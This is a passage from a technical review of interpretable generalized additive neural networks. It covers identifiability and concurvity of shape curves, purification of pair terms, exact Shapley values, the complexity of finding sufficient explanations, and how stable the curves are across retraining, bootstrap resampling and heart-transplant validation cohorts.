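
f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

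with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As λ increased, the two curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, so the contribution of each feature remained hard to interpret. They suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence. This was a demanding test, since f contains an interaction that no additive model can represent exactly. Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as sloping downwards, but even that depends on how we write the function. Because min(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½|x₁ − x₂|, it also equals 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|, in which the individual effects slope upwards.

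Pfeuffer and colleagues object that decorrelation targets the wrong effect. They divide the effect of X into the part that Z can predict and the remainder, which they call the *residual effect*. A function that is uncorrelated with every function of Z is at least as close to the residual effect as to the full one. In the example x₁ + x₂, the full effect of the first feature is x₁ and its residual effect is x₁ − 0.5x₂, which no curve in x₁ alone can represent. They therefore judged the penalised network by how well it recovered the residual effect, and even used the true answer to choose the best λ. Their own method still approached the residual effect faster as the sample grew.

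### Do different fitting methods find the same curves?

Zhang and colleagues also took an example from the statistician Kovács with seven features, of which only x₁, x₅ and x₆ directly affect the outcome. But x₅ is x₃² plus a little noise, so a curve in x₃ can stand in for the curve in x₅. They trained additive networks on different sets of features:

| Features used | Test error (root mean square) |
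|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 ± 0.0096 |
| x₁, x₅, x₆ | 0.5281 ± 0.0123 |
| x₁, x₃, x₆ | 0.5387 ± 0.0092 |

The gap between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs in the second, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the correct set. The third set is also partly right, because x₅ is generated from x₃ and changing x₃ would therefore change the outcome through x₅. Which set is better depends on whether someone could intervene on x₃ or only on x₅.

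Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) studies the set of all additive models whose loss stays below a chosen limit, which would let an expert see how much a curve can change before accuracy drops.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, compared several ways of reaching an additive model, including one that starts from an ordinary network and penalises its interactions. The penalty takes two cases, x and x̃, and swaps the value of feature i between them:

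Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

For an additive function, every curve's contribution cancels and Qᵢ is zero. For f = x₁x₂ and the cases (1, 1) and (2, 3), swapping x₁ gives Q₁ = 1 − 2 − 3 + 6 = 2. If every feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others, Qᵢ is zero for all features and all pairs of cases only when the function is additive. The training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the average squared Qᵢ. On California house prices, a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378.

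Di Cecco then plotted the curves from four exactly additive models of the same data: a network with separate paths for each feature, backfitting, a shared network that computes every curve, and an ensemble of one-split decision trees. For median income, the curves coincided over the whole range. For house age, latitude and longitude, they coincided where there were many cases. They diverged in the tails of features such as average occupancy, where there were few cases. The curves from the penalised ordinary network moved towards the same shapes as λ increased.

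The paper compares accuracy on several datasets, but it compares the curves only for California housing, and by eye. The curves can't all be identical, because the trees had a mean squared error of 0.338 and the other three models had errors between 0.376 and 0.388. Di Cecco also warns that average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the agreement on their curves may reflect the models' shared tendency to produce smooth shapes as much as information in the data.

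Under perfect concurvity, two fully trained models can learn different curves even where data are dense. All three models in the severity-score table have the same error, and more training would not reduce it. This contradicts Di Cecco's conclusion that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished training. The quadrilateral penalty would not favour any of the three models, because all are additive and Qᵢ is zero in each. Di Cecco proposes combining this penalty with the concurvity penalty but has not tested the combination.

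### Exchanges between curves and pair terms

Pair terms can trade effects with single-feature curves even when the features are independent, as in the blood-pressure formula, and the exchange can reverse a curve's direction. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The two sides of the equation are equal for every input, so no new case could distinguish them, but the separate curve for x₁ rises in the left-hand formula and falls in the right-hand one.

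Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, take models that have already been trained and apply the usual convention that a pair term must average zero along each of its features. Suppose a drug raises a risk score by 1, but only in people who drink alcohol. One model could put this whole effect in the pair term. Another could add 1 for the drug and 1 for alcohol, then subtract 1 from anyone with either or both. The drug seems harmful by itself in the second model, although both models give everyone the same score.

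*Purification* converts both models to the same form. It treats the pair term as a table, with a row for each value of one feature and a column for each value of the other. It subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the first feature's curve, does the same with the columns and the second feature's curve, and repeats until all the averages are zero. Finally, it centres the curves. If half of the people take the drug, half drink and the two are independent, the result is:

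- an intercept of 0.25;
- +0.25 for taking the drug and −0.25 for not taking it, with the same values for alcohol;
- a pair term of +0.25 for people with both or neither, and −0.25 for people with exactly one.

The drug now has an average effect of 0.5. If 80% of people drank, its purified effect would be 0.8, even though the model is the same. The purified effect therefore depends on the weights used in the averages, much as partial responses depended on the choice between anchored and averaged effects. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights come from the true distribution of the features, which is rarely known.

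They applied the method to boosted trees, whose step-shaped functions fit easily into tables. In a model of California house prices, the term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not afterwards. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice of weights changed the shape of the purified curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, near a value of 50.

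Park and colleagues build a similar convention into a neural network. Each building block for a single feature averages zero by design, and pair terms consist of products of such blocks, so they average zero along both features. The researchers tested on three simulated problems whether the size of each fitted term showed which terms were present in the true function. Their network had AUCs between 0.94 and 1. Neural additive models with unrestricted pair terms had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

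Purification can't resolve the severity-score example because it has no pair term to purify. Ordinary correlation between features is less of an obstacle to unique curves. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) gives conditions under which centred curves are unique even when the features are dependent and the curves are correlated. Those conditions rule out exact dependence.

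### Is it enough to show the whole model?

One view is that none of this matters for explaining a GANN, because the plots show everything it does. *Exploring and Interacting* describes additive models as interpretable because a reader can see the entire model in its graphs. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits such models to nucleotide sequences, also says that without interaction terms its ten curves "show the whole model".

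This is right for the deployed model, and it remains right when the dependence breaks. Before the hospital changes its formula, anyone who looks at the third model's score curve can see that a higher score would lower the prediction. Accuracy tests on past patients would not reveal this. The possibility of an exchange therefore makes it more important to inspect the deployed curves.

The opposing view is that a curve can't be read as the effect of its feature if a different curve could give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues urge caution in describing additive models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Their objection applies when someone goes from "this model subtracts points for a high score" to "a high score protects patients". The curve, though exact, supports only the first statement.

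The two positions are about different claims, but papers often switch between them. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) says that identifiability is "not directly related to interpretability", then adds constraints so that each curve represents a unique contribution. Those constraints centre the terms and separate single-feature curves from pair terms, but they do not prevent part of an effect from moving from one single-feature curve to another. *SeqMaestro* uses the shapes of its curves to suggest follow-up studies, which is easier to defend because an experiment can change one feature while holding the others fixed.

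When no experiment is possible, interpreting two curves together is safer than interpreting each alone, because an exchange between them leaves their sum unchanged for every observed case. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports a simulation in which two nearly equal features received curves that were almost mirror images. Each feature looked important alone, but together they contributed almost nothing.

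A single curve is more trustworthy if its feature is only weakly related to the other features. Median income in California is an example, since its curve barely changed under the concurvity penalty and was the same for all of Di Cecco's fitting methods. But income may be correlated with something the housing data don't record, such as the quality of local schools, and its curve would then include part of that effect.

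## What can be computed exactly from the curves?

A GANN's curves show exactly how the deployed model adds up each prediction. Readers often also want to know how much credit each feature deserves, which features were enough to determine a decision, or whether a feature could ever change it. Some of these answers take one subtraction, but others can be infeasible for any computer to calculate, even when every curve is known.

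### Shapley values by subtraction

SHAP usually estimates Shapley values by running a model on many altered inputs. An additive model doesn't need this. Take two features and the logit β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and let b₁ and b₂ be the baselines, the amounts that the two terms contribute while their features are unknown. The Shapley value of x₁ averages the change in the logit over the two orders in which the features can become known:

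- If x₁ comes first, the logit goes from β₀ + b₁ + b₂ to β₀ + f₁(x₁) + b₂.
- If x₁ comes second, the logit goes from β₀ + b₁ + f₂(x₂) to β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂).

Both changes equal f₁(x₁) − b₁, so their average does too. With more features, the other terms cancel in the same way.

The baseline depends on how we treat an unknown feature. Walters and colleagues set it to its median, so b₁ is the curve's height at the median. If we average over the training data instead, b₁ is the curve's average height, which is zero after centring. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model however strongly the features depend on each other, provided that the averaging ignores this dependence.

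If the averaging accounts for the dependence between features, the result no longer holds, because a feature that the model ignores can receive credit, as body mass index did in the mortality model. Suppose the logit is x₁, so the curve for x₂ is flat, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Learning x₂ first changes the expected logit from 0 to 0.5x₂, and learning it second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0.25x₂. At (2, 2), the logit is 2 and the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.5.

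A pair term splits equally between its two features if it contributes nothing until both are known. Anchored pair terms meet this condition when unknown features are set to their medians, and averaged ones meet it when we average over independent features. The feature that becomes known second then gets credit for the whole pair term. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) gives the general rule that a term for k features splits into k equal parts.

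The logit −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, decomposed earlier in both ways, shows how much the baseline matters. At (1, 2):

| Baseline | Term for x₁ | Term for x₂ | Pair term | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.875 | 4.875 |

Both rows are exact. For a refined PRN, halving the pair terms works only after a new decomposition, as in PRN-Lasso.

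A feature's Shapley value includes half of each pair term involving that feature, so it also depends on other features. With the median baseline, the Shapley value of x₁ at x₁ = 1 is 2 + 1.5x₂, so people with the same x₁ can have very different values. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to explain why plots of Shapley values against a feature often show a scatter of points instead of a curve. Their *n-Shapley values* list interactions of up to n features separately, and the scatter disappears once n equals the number of features.

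### Why probabilities are different

Suppose someone with baseline values has a logit of −4, smoking adds 2 and age adds 4. The probability of disease then rises from 1.8% to 88.1%, but each feature's share of the rise depends on the order:

| | Smoking | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking becomes known first | +10.1 points | +76.2 points |
| Age becomes known first | +38.1 points | +48.2 points |
| Shapley value | +24.1 points | +62.2 points |

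Age contributes twice as much as smoking on the logit scale and about 2.6 times as much on the probability scale. For a smoker of the baseline age, smoking would contribute only 10.1 percentage points. Smoking's Shapley value for the probability therefore depends on age, so no single curve for smoking can give it, even though the logit contains no interaction.

Averaging over unknown features is also much harder for the probability than for the logit. With 30 independent yes-or-no features, the average logit is the intercept plus the average height of each of the 30 curves. The average probability depends on about a billion combinations of values, because the sigmoid of an average is not the average of the sigmoids. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that for independent features, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing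 the model's average output. It also shows that this can be intractable even for logistic regression, whose curves are all straight lines. Sampling can still give a good estimate.

### A network trained to output its own Shapley values

An additive model has simple Shapley values because it leaves out interactions. Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, tried to keep the interactions and train the network to produce the values. Their model, SASANet, adds one term per feature, and as in a SENN each term can depend on the whole input. It has two parts:

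1. A sequential module receives a case's features in random order. At each step it outputs the amount that the newest feature adds, given those already received. Training makes the running total predict the outcome after every step, so the module learns to predict from incomplete inputs.
2. An attribution module receives all the features at once and outputs one number for each. Training pulls each number towards the amounts that the sequential module gave that feature in different orders.

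The attribution module minimises squared error, so the best single number for a feature is the average of its contributions. If a feature adds 1.75 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, that average is 2.875, which is its Shapley value. The deployed prediction is the sum of these numbers plus a constant.

Sun and colleagues prove that SASANet's attributions converge to the Shapley values of the network's own output. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible network, training that reaches the optimum, and enough sampled feature orders. To check a trained network, they computed reference values for 1,000 test cases per dataset, using 10,000 feature orders each. SASANet's typical error was at most 0.113, even on artificially shifted data, while KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, had errors of at least 0.348. This comparison favours SASANet because the reference values use its way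 of handling missing features. KernelSHAP replaces missing features with values from other cases, so part of its measured error comes from this difference.

On data for detecting Higgs bosons, the network predicted almost as well as a multilayer perceptron (AUC of 0.872 versus 0.877) and better than a neural additive model (0.775) or a SENN (0.756). The differences were much smaller on census income data, where all four models scored between 0.942 and 0.954.

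SASANet learns from real cases with some features missing, so its attributions reflect correlations between features, and one feature can receive credit for what it reveals about another, as x₂ did above. For one Higgs case, KernelSHAP gave two related measurements attributions of −6.26 and +6.14, which almost cancelled, while SASANet's largest attribution was 0.7. Sun and colleagues consider the KernelSHAP values exaggerated. But SASANet's smaller values don't show how the prediction would change if only one of those measurements changed.

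### Which features settle the decision?

Shapley values divide a score among the features. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The smallest such set is usually the most useful.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the contributions add up to at least 0. An applicant's income contributes 2, savings 1 and debts −0.5, for a total of 2.5. The lowest values of the three curves are −1, −1 and −1.5.

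| Held fixed | Worst case | Approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5 | No |
| Income | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Income and savings | 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Income and debts | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |

Savings alone and debts alone are also not sufficient, so the smallest sufficient sets have two features. There are two such sets. One includes the debts, even though they count against the applicant, because holding them fixed rules out worse values.

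A feature's drop is the difference between its current contribution and its lowest possible contribution. The drops are 3 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for debts. A set is sufficient if the drops of all the features outside it add up to no more than the total of 2.5. To find a smallest set, we can fix the features with the largest drops first. This ranking can differ sharply from the ranking by contribution, because a feature that contributes 5 but can never contribute less than 4.9 has a drop of only 0.1.

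The worst case lets the free features take any combination of values. Under concurvity, some of those combinations may never occur, so the guarantee can require fixing more features than would be necessary for real applicants.

### Easy and hard questions about additive models

The loan example was easy because we knew the lowest point of every curve. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) works out when a computer can answer such questions efficiently. It compares curves made of cubic splines, neural networks and boosted trees, as well as features that take a few listed values, whole numbers from a wide range, or continuous values.

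In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless widely held assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

| Question | Few listed values, any curves | Wide or continuous range, splines | Wide or continuous range, neural networks or trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
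| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the fewest features whose change could reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is a feature's Shapley value for the sum? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is its Shapley value for the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Can this feature ever affect the decision? | Hard | Easy if continuous, otherwise hard | Hard |

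The first three rows depend on finding the lowest or highest point of each curve. If a feature takes only a few listed values, a computer can try them all. A cubic spline can reach its lowest point only at the end of a piece or where its slope is zero, and finding the zero-slope points means solving one quadratic equation per piece. A deep neural network with a single input can have exponentially many bends, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding its lowest point is hard in the worst case.

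The subtraction rule still holds in the fourth row. Reading the curve's height at the applicant's value is easy, but the baseline is hard to compute because it requires the exact average of a neural network's curve over the whole range. Averaging over the training cases avoids this, but the baseline is then defined by those cases.

The model makes its yes-or-no decision by applying a threshold to the sum, which causes the same problem as the sigmoid. The last row is hard to compute for discrete features because a feature that can change the sum by at most 0.4 matters only if some combination of the others puts the sum within 0.4 of the threshold, and 30 yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations.

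These are worst-case results, and a small network's curve may be easy to analyse. Bassan and colleagues also suggest two remedies. Grouping a feature's values into a few bins moves a model into the first column, and rounding its weights can make the Shapley values of a decision computable in that column too. Either change alters the model slightly, so the exact answers apply to the modified model.

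Additivity makes some of these questions easier to answer. When features take a few listed values, every question marked easy in the first column is hard for an ordinary neural network. With continuous features, most of this advantage disappears, but finding the smallest sufficient set is still easier for a neural additive model than for an ordinary network.

### Finding the smallest set for a neural additive model

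Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned that advantage into an algorithm. It relies on a *verifier*, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above a given level for every input in a range. The free features may move only a limited distance from their current values, so the guarantee is local. For a positive decision, the algorithm works as follows:

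1. For each curve separately, the verifier finds rough lower and upper bounds on the output within the allowed range.
2. The algorithm takes the midpoint of the bounds and asks the verifier whether the curve always stays above it. If so, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound on the curve's minimum; if not, it becomes the new upper bound.
3. The halving continues until the intervals for the features' possible drops no longer overlap, which gives a ranking from largest drop to smallest.
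4. The algorithm tests whether fixing the first half of the ranking guarantees the decision. It then tries a shorter or longer list, halving the remaining options each time, until it finds the shortest one that works.

Ranking the features rarely requires exact minima. In the loan example, if the income curve's minimum lies between −2 and −0.75, income's drop is between 2.75 and 4. If the savings curve's minimum lies between −1.25 and −0.5, the drop for savings is between 1.5 and 2.25. The smallest possible drop for income is larger than the largest possible drop for savings, so income must rank higher and step 3 can stop comparing the two.

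The shortest list is also a smallest sufficient set. Replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger drop can only improve the worst case, so if the top three features aren't enough, no other three are. With 24 features, step 4 takes about five tests, whereas trying every subset would take almost 17 million. Separating two nearly equal drops in step 3 takes longer, but for the usual hidden units the number of steps still grows only in proportion to the model's size.

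Earlier methods start with every feature fixed and free them one by one, keeping each change that preserves the guarantee. The result depends on the order. Suppose the score is 3 and the possible drops are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Freeing the feature with a drop of 3 first uses up the whole margin, so the other three must stay fixed. Freeing those three instead leaves only one fixed. Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of the older method, one using a fixed order and one using the model's sensitivity to each feature:

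| Dataset | New algorithm | Fixed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new explanations are much shorter in most comparisons. On the home-equity data, however, the algorithm was the slowest of the three. It took five minutes per applicant, which is long for a model that is supposed to be understandable at a glance.

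Reading the lowest points off the plots can produce a wrong guarantee, even when the network is exactly additive, because a plotted curve is drawn from samples. Bassan and colleagues replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. They attribute the failures to peaks and dips between the sampled points.

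### What happens when features interact

The ranking works because each feature's possible drop does not depend on the other features. If the model has a pair term for savings and income, the drop for savings can depend on whether income is also free to change. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard for a neural additive model with interactions, even among a small fixed number of features, as for an unrestricted network. In the worst case, the number of calls to the verifier grows exponentially.

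They offer two ways around this. One is to demand a stronger guarantee, in which every term may choose its own value for a shared feature. Take three yes-or-no features with values (1, 0, 1), where only x₂ is free, and two pair terms:

| | Term for x₁ and x₂ | Term for x₂ and x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so fixing x₁ and x₃ guarantees a positive decision. Under the stronger requirement, one term can use x₂ = 0 while the other uses x₂ = 1, which gives −4, so the same set fails. A set that passes the stronger test always passes the ordinary one, but it may be larger than necessary. The stronger test lets the algorithm bound each term's worst loss separately and use an optimisation program to find the smallest set that passes it. The algorithm runs this program once with pessimistic bounds and once with optimistic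 ones, and tightens the bounds until both give the same size.

The other way is to restrict the model so that terms that share features form small, separate groups. The algorithm can then treat each group as a single term. Because no feature belongs to two groups, the stronger guarantee and the ordinary one are equivalent, and the algorithm finds a true smallest set.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets, using models with single-feature and pair terms. When the models included all pairs, the method with the stronger guarantee was faster than both older methods on eight datasets but gave the smallest sets on only four. When the models were restricted to small groups of features, the new method gave the smallest sets on all nine. On home-equity loans, its sets contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the older methods, and it took about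 12 minutes per case instead of 50 or more. The restricted model was also slightly more accurate on this dataset than the one with all pairs (74.1% against 72.5%). Larger groups quickly became difficult. On bicycle rentals, the method solved every case with interactions of up to three features but often had difficulty finishing with four.

A very small set isn't always informative. On the breast cancer data, the smallest sets contained 1.6% of the features on average. If this is the usual version with 30 features, that is about half a feature per patient, so the set must be empty for at least half of the patients. No change within the allowed distance could reverse those patients' decisions, which is reassuring, but a doctor can't learn from an empty set what the decision was based on.

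Anyone with the curves and pair terms can check a single prediction by hand. But it can be hard to compute what would guarantee the decision, or how much a feature contributed to the probability, even though the whole formula is visible.

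## Do the curves hold up under retraining, resampling and new patients?

A neural network is trained from random starting weights on one sample of people. Different starting weights or a different sample might have produced different curves, even though each fitted GANN's curves would still describe that model exactly. Anyone who wants to use a curve to learn about patients, rather than about one model, needs to know how much the curve would change if the network were trained again with other starting weights or another sample.

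### Ten random starts

Lisboa and colleagues applied the partial response method to five public datasets, with ten random starts of the source network on each. The table gives the average test AUC in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Source network | PRN | PRN-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 89.9 (3.6) | 89.9 (0.6) | 90.0 (0.6) |
| German loans | 81.1 (1.5) | 81.3 (0.4) | 81.2 (0.5) |
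| Ionosphere (radar) | 94.6 (1.4) | 98.1 (0.4) | 98.1 (0.4) |
| Breast cancer, original | 99.8 (0.0) | 99.6 (0.1) | 99.7 (0.1) |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic | 99.3 (0.0) | 99.3 (0.2) | 99.4 (0.0) |

On the first three datasets, the PRN's AUC varied less than a third as much as the source network's. On the breast cancer data, the source networks hardly varied. On the diabetes data, ten source networks of quite different quality led to PRNs with almost the same AUC. This is further evidence against close agreement between the PRNs and their source networks.

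The selected features were fairly consistent too. On the diabetes data, every run chose the same four, and four of the ten runs added the number of pregnancies. On the radar data, eight runs chose the same five features. On the loan data, three features appeared in every run. A model with only those three had an AUC of 0.789, with a 95% interval from 0.729 to 0.849. The interval includes the 0.813 of the full model with 13 features, so we can't tell from the 300 test applicants whether the other ten features matter. For the original breast cancer data, Lisboa and colleagues chose six features because this made the selection completely stable, so the stability was partly a reason for choosing the model and isn't an independent finding about it.

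They also report that the curves were almost identical from run to run, but they don't measure the distance between them.

Agreement across random starts shows that the result doesn't depend on where training began. It can't show much more, because every run uses the same patients and penalties. Lisboa and colleagues compare the PRN's stability with that of linear models, which have a single best fit. A logistic regression returns the same coefficients every time, but nobody takes that as evidence that they are right. In the example of smoking and lighters, a penalty on large weights would split the effect evenly between the two in every run, so the curves would be wrong even though they were the same each time.

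Later runs in Walters's thesis suggest that the selection of features depends on the set-up. On the same diabetes data, the number of pregnancies had its own curve in all ten runs, whereas it had appeared in four of the earlier runs. On the loan data, the status of the applicant's checking account appeared in every run of the averaged version but not in every run of the anchored version. If the 2019 paper numbers the features in the dataset's usual order, this status was one of the three features that appeared in all of that paper's runs, which were also anchored.

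### Resampling the patients

One of Lisboa and colleagues' own criteria for an explanation is consistency: "How robust are the explanations to perturbations in the data?" Retraining from a new random start doesn't test this, because the data stay the same. Walters perturbed the data with a *bootstrap*, which draws a new training set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all.

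Walters drew 100 such samples from the diabetes data, fitted a support vector machine to each, extracted its anchored partial responses and selected among them with the lasso. The resulting models had an average test AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.747 for the support vector machines, which had overfitted (their average training AUC was 1). The lasso kept at least 14 of the 28 candidate terms in every sample, and usually nearly all of them. Selections that include nearly all the terms will overlap heavily anyway, so this is weak evidence for the stability Walters infers from it. The PRN needed only four or five terms on these data, and the thesis doesn't repeat the bootstrap for a PRN.

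The thesis plots the average curve for each feature with 95% error bars, calculated as

average ± 1.96 × s / √100

where s is the standard deviation of the 100 curves at that point. Dividing by √100 gives the precision of the average curve, not the spread of the individual ones. Suppose that at some body mass index the contributions average +0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.6. The error bar runs from 0.38 to 0.62, which looks reassuring. But if the contributions follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −0.7 and +1.7, and one refit in five puts the contribution below zero. A hospital would deploy one model, not the average of 100, so the wider range is the relevant one. With 10,000 resamples the bars would be ten times narrower still, without a single additional patient.

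The same division makes the AUC intervals narrow. Walters calls the improvement over the support vector machine statistically significant because the two intervals don't overlap, but all 100 refits were tested on the same patients. The intervals therefore don't show how much the comparison could change on a different test set.

The bars are narrow near each feature's median and widen towards the extremes, partly because there are few patients there. Walters sensibly recommends reading the curves cautiously at the extremes. Anchoring also contributes to the pattern, because every curve is set to zero at the median and so the refits have to agree there, however many patients there are. If the curves were straight lines with different slopes, the bars would widen steadily away from the median even if the data were equally dense everywhere.

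### Shapes inherited from the source model

In another analysis of the diabetes data, also with a support vector machine, the risk curves for glucose and body mass index rose slightly at very low values. Walters suggests that unusually low values may be unhealthy, but warns that the rise may instead reflect the geometry of the source model.

The machine's score is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on training cases, plus a constant. Far from any training case, the bumps fade and the score returns to the constant, so a rising or falling curve may have to turn back regardless of how the feature relates to the disease. A bootstrap can't reveal this because every refit uses the same kind of bump. For the bootstrap study, Walters also excluded settings that would make the model nearly linear, reasoning that a linear model would need no explanation. This exclusion makes some curvature likely from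 the outset.

Fitting a different kind of model is a better check, because its distortions will probably be different.

### Curves for intensive-care patients

Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues made such a comparison for one feature in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*. They modelled hospital deaths among the 7,532 intensive-care admissions described earlier, and plotted three of the PRN-Lasso's curves together with the source network's. One is the falling curve for the Glasgow Coma Scale. In the second, risk rises as respiratory rate moves away from the average in either direction, more steeply for fast breathing. In the third, risk rises as body temperature falls, and the curve is almost straight over the range where most patients lie. Refinement changed all three curves only slightly.

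They then plotted the coma-score curve from four other models. Two were a spline model and an *explainable boosting machine*, which is an additive model built from small decision trees. For the other two, boosted trees and a support vector machine, the curves were extracted partial responses. All four curves also fall. The boosted trees' curve is noisy, the explainable boosting machine's has steps, and the support vector machine's has a bend that Walters and colleagues suspect is an artefact.

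This agreement is better evidence than retraining from ten random starts, because the methods have different weaknesses. But all the models learned from the same patients, and deep unconsciousness was already known to be dangerous. The comparison would have been more informative for respiratory rate, where the shape is less obvious.

The choice of features was less stable than the coma-score curve. With average vital signs as inputs, the PRN-Lasso had a separate curve for diastolic blood pressure but none for systolic pressure, which appeared only in a pair term with the coma score. When the inputs also included how much each vital sign varied, systolic pressure gained its own curve and diastolic pressure disappeared. The AUC was almost the same in both cases. The two pressures usually rise and fall together, so either can largely replace the other as an input. A doctor therefore shouldn't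 conclude from one model that only diastolic pressure matters.

Dependence between features caused a more serious problem in *Using MLP partial responses to explain in-hospital mortality in ICU*, a study by Olier, Sansom and colleagues from the same group. It plotted unrefined curves from a network with 25 features, including the coma scale's three components (eye opening, movement and speech) and their total. The risk rose as speech improved, up to a score of 3, but fell as the total improved. An anchored curve for speech changes the speech score while holding the other two scores and the total at their medians. A patient's scores can't change this way, because the total is the sum of the three.

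The same dependence appears in the study's logistic regression. The coefficients for average eye opening and average total were −4.69 and +3.92, each with a standard error of about 7.5. No feature outside this group of four had a standard error above 0.25. Raising the eye score by one point also raises the total by one, so the combined effect is −0.77, a sensible value that can't be read from either coefficient alone. Eye opening and speech were not significant, more likely because the model included both the total and its parts than because, as Olier and colleagues say, logistic regression can't represent their curved effects.

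They explained several other shapes after seeing them. The fall in risk for heavier patients matched the "obesity paradox" in the medical literature. They noted that the continued fall in risk at oxygen saturations above 98% contradicted research on oxygen toxicity. Many different curves could match some published finding, so a match is weaker evidence if nobody predicted the shape beforehand.

### Heart transplants in later years and other countries

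The most demanding test of a PRN on new patients comes from *Enhanced survival prediction using explainable artificial intelligence in heart transplantation* (Lisboa, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2022). They trained the model to predict death within a year of a transplant, using 31,315 US transplants from 1997 to 2013, and chose its settings using another 6,120 from 2014 to 2016. The final test used 4,750 transplants from 2017 and 2018, whose outcomes were hidden from the developers. These patients were older and more often had diabetes than those in the training data, but a smaller share died (9.8% against 12.3%).

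The final PRN-Lasso had nine single-feature curves and one pair term. The table compares it with four other models on the 2017–2018 patients. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted more deaths than occurred.

| Model | AUC | 95% interval | Predicted deaths / actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRN-Lasso | 0.628 | 0.602–0.654 | 0.89 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.634 | 0.607–0.660 | not given |
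| IHTSA, a neural network model | 0.635 | 0.609–0.662 | 1.43 |
| IHTSA, retrained | 0.643 | 0.617–0.669 | 1.45 |
| IMPACT, a points score | 0.602 | 0.575–0.628 | 1.29 |

The PRN-Lasso ranked patients about as well as IHTSA and predicted the number of deaths much better. Lisboa and colleagues call IHTSA a deep learning model, although it combines ten networks with only one hidden layer each. IHTSA was also at a disadvantage because the US registry had stopped recording two of the model's 43 inputs, which Lisboa and colleagues filled with random values from earlier years. The retrained version leaves the two inputs out.

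The PRN-Lasso was better calibrated because survival has improved over the years, and its curve for the year of transplant could continue that trend beyond 2013. IHTSA groups years into eras, and its original training data ended in 2010. The PRN-Lasso predicted 11% too few deaths, so its extended curve may have fallen slightly too far.

Lisboa and colleagues then applied the same model to 2,293 Scandinavian transplants from 1997 to 2018. The AUC was 0.626 (interval 0.588 to 0.665). Only 982 of these patients had complete records. For the others, the team replaced missing values with medians, so those features contributed nothing. Among the complete records, the AUC was 0.634 (0.570 to 0.698) and calibration was almost perfect. The team didn't test IHTSA on these patients.

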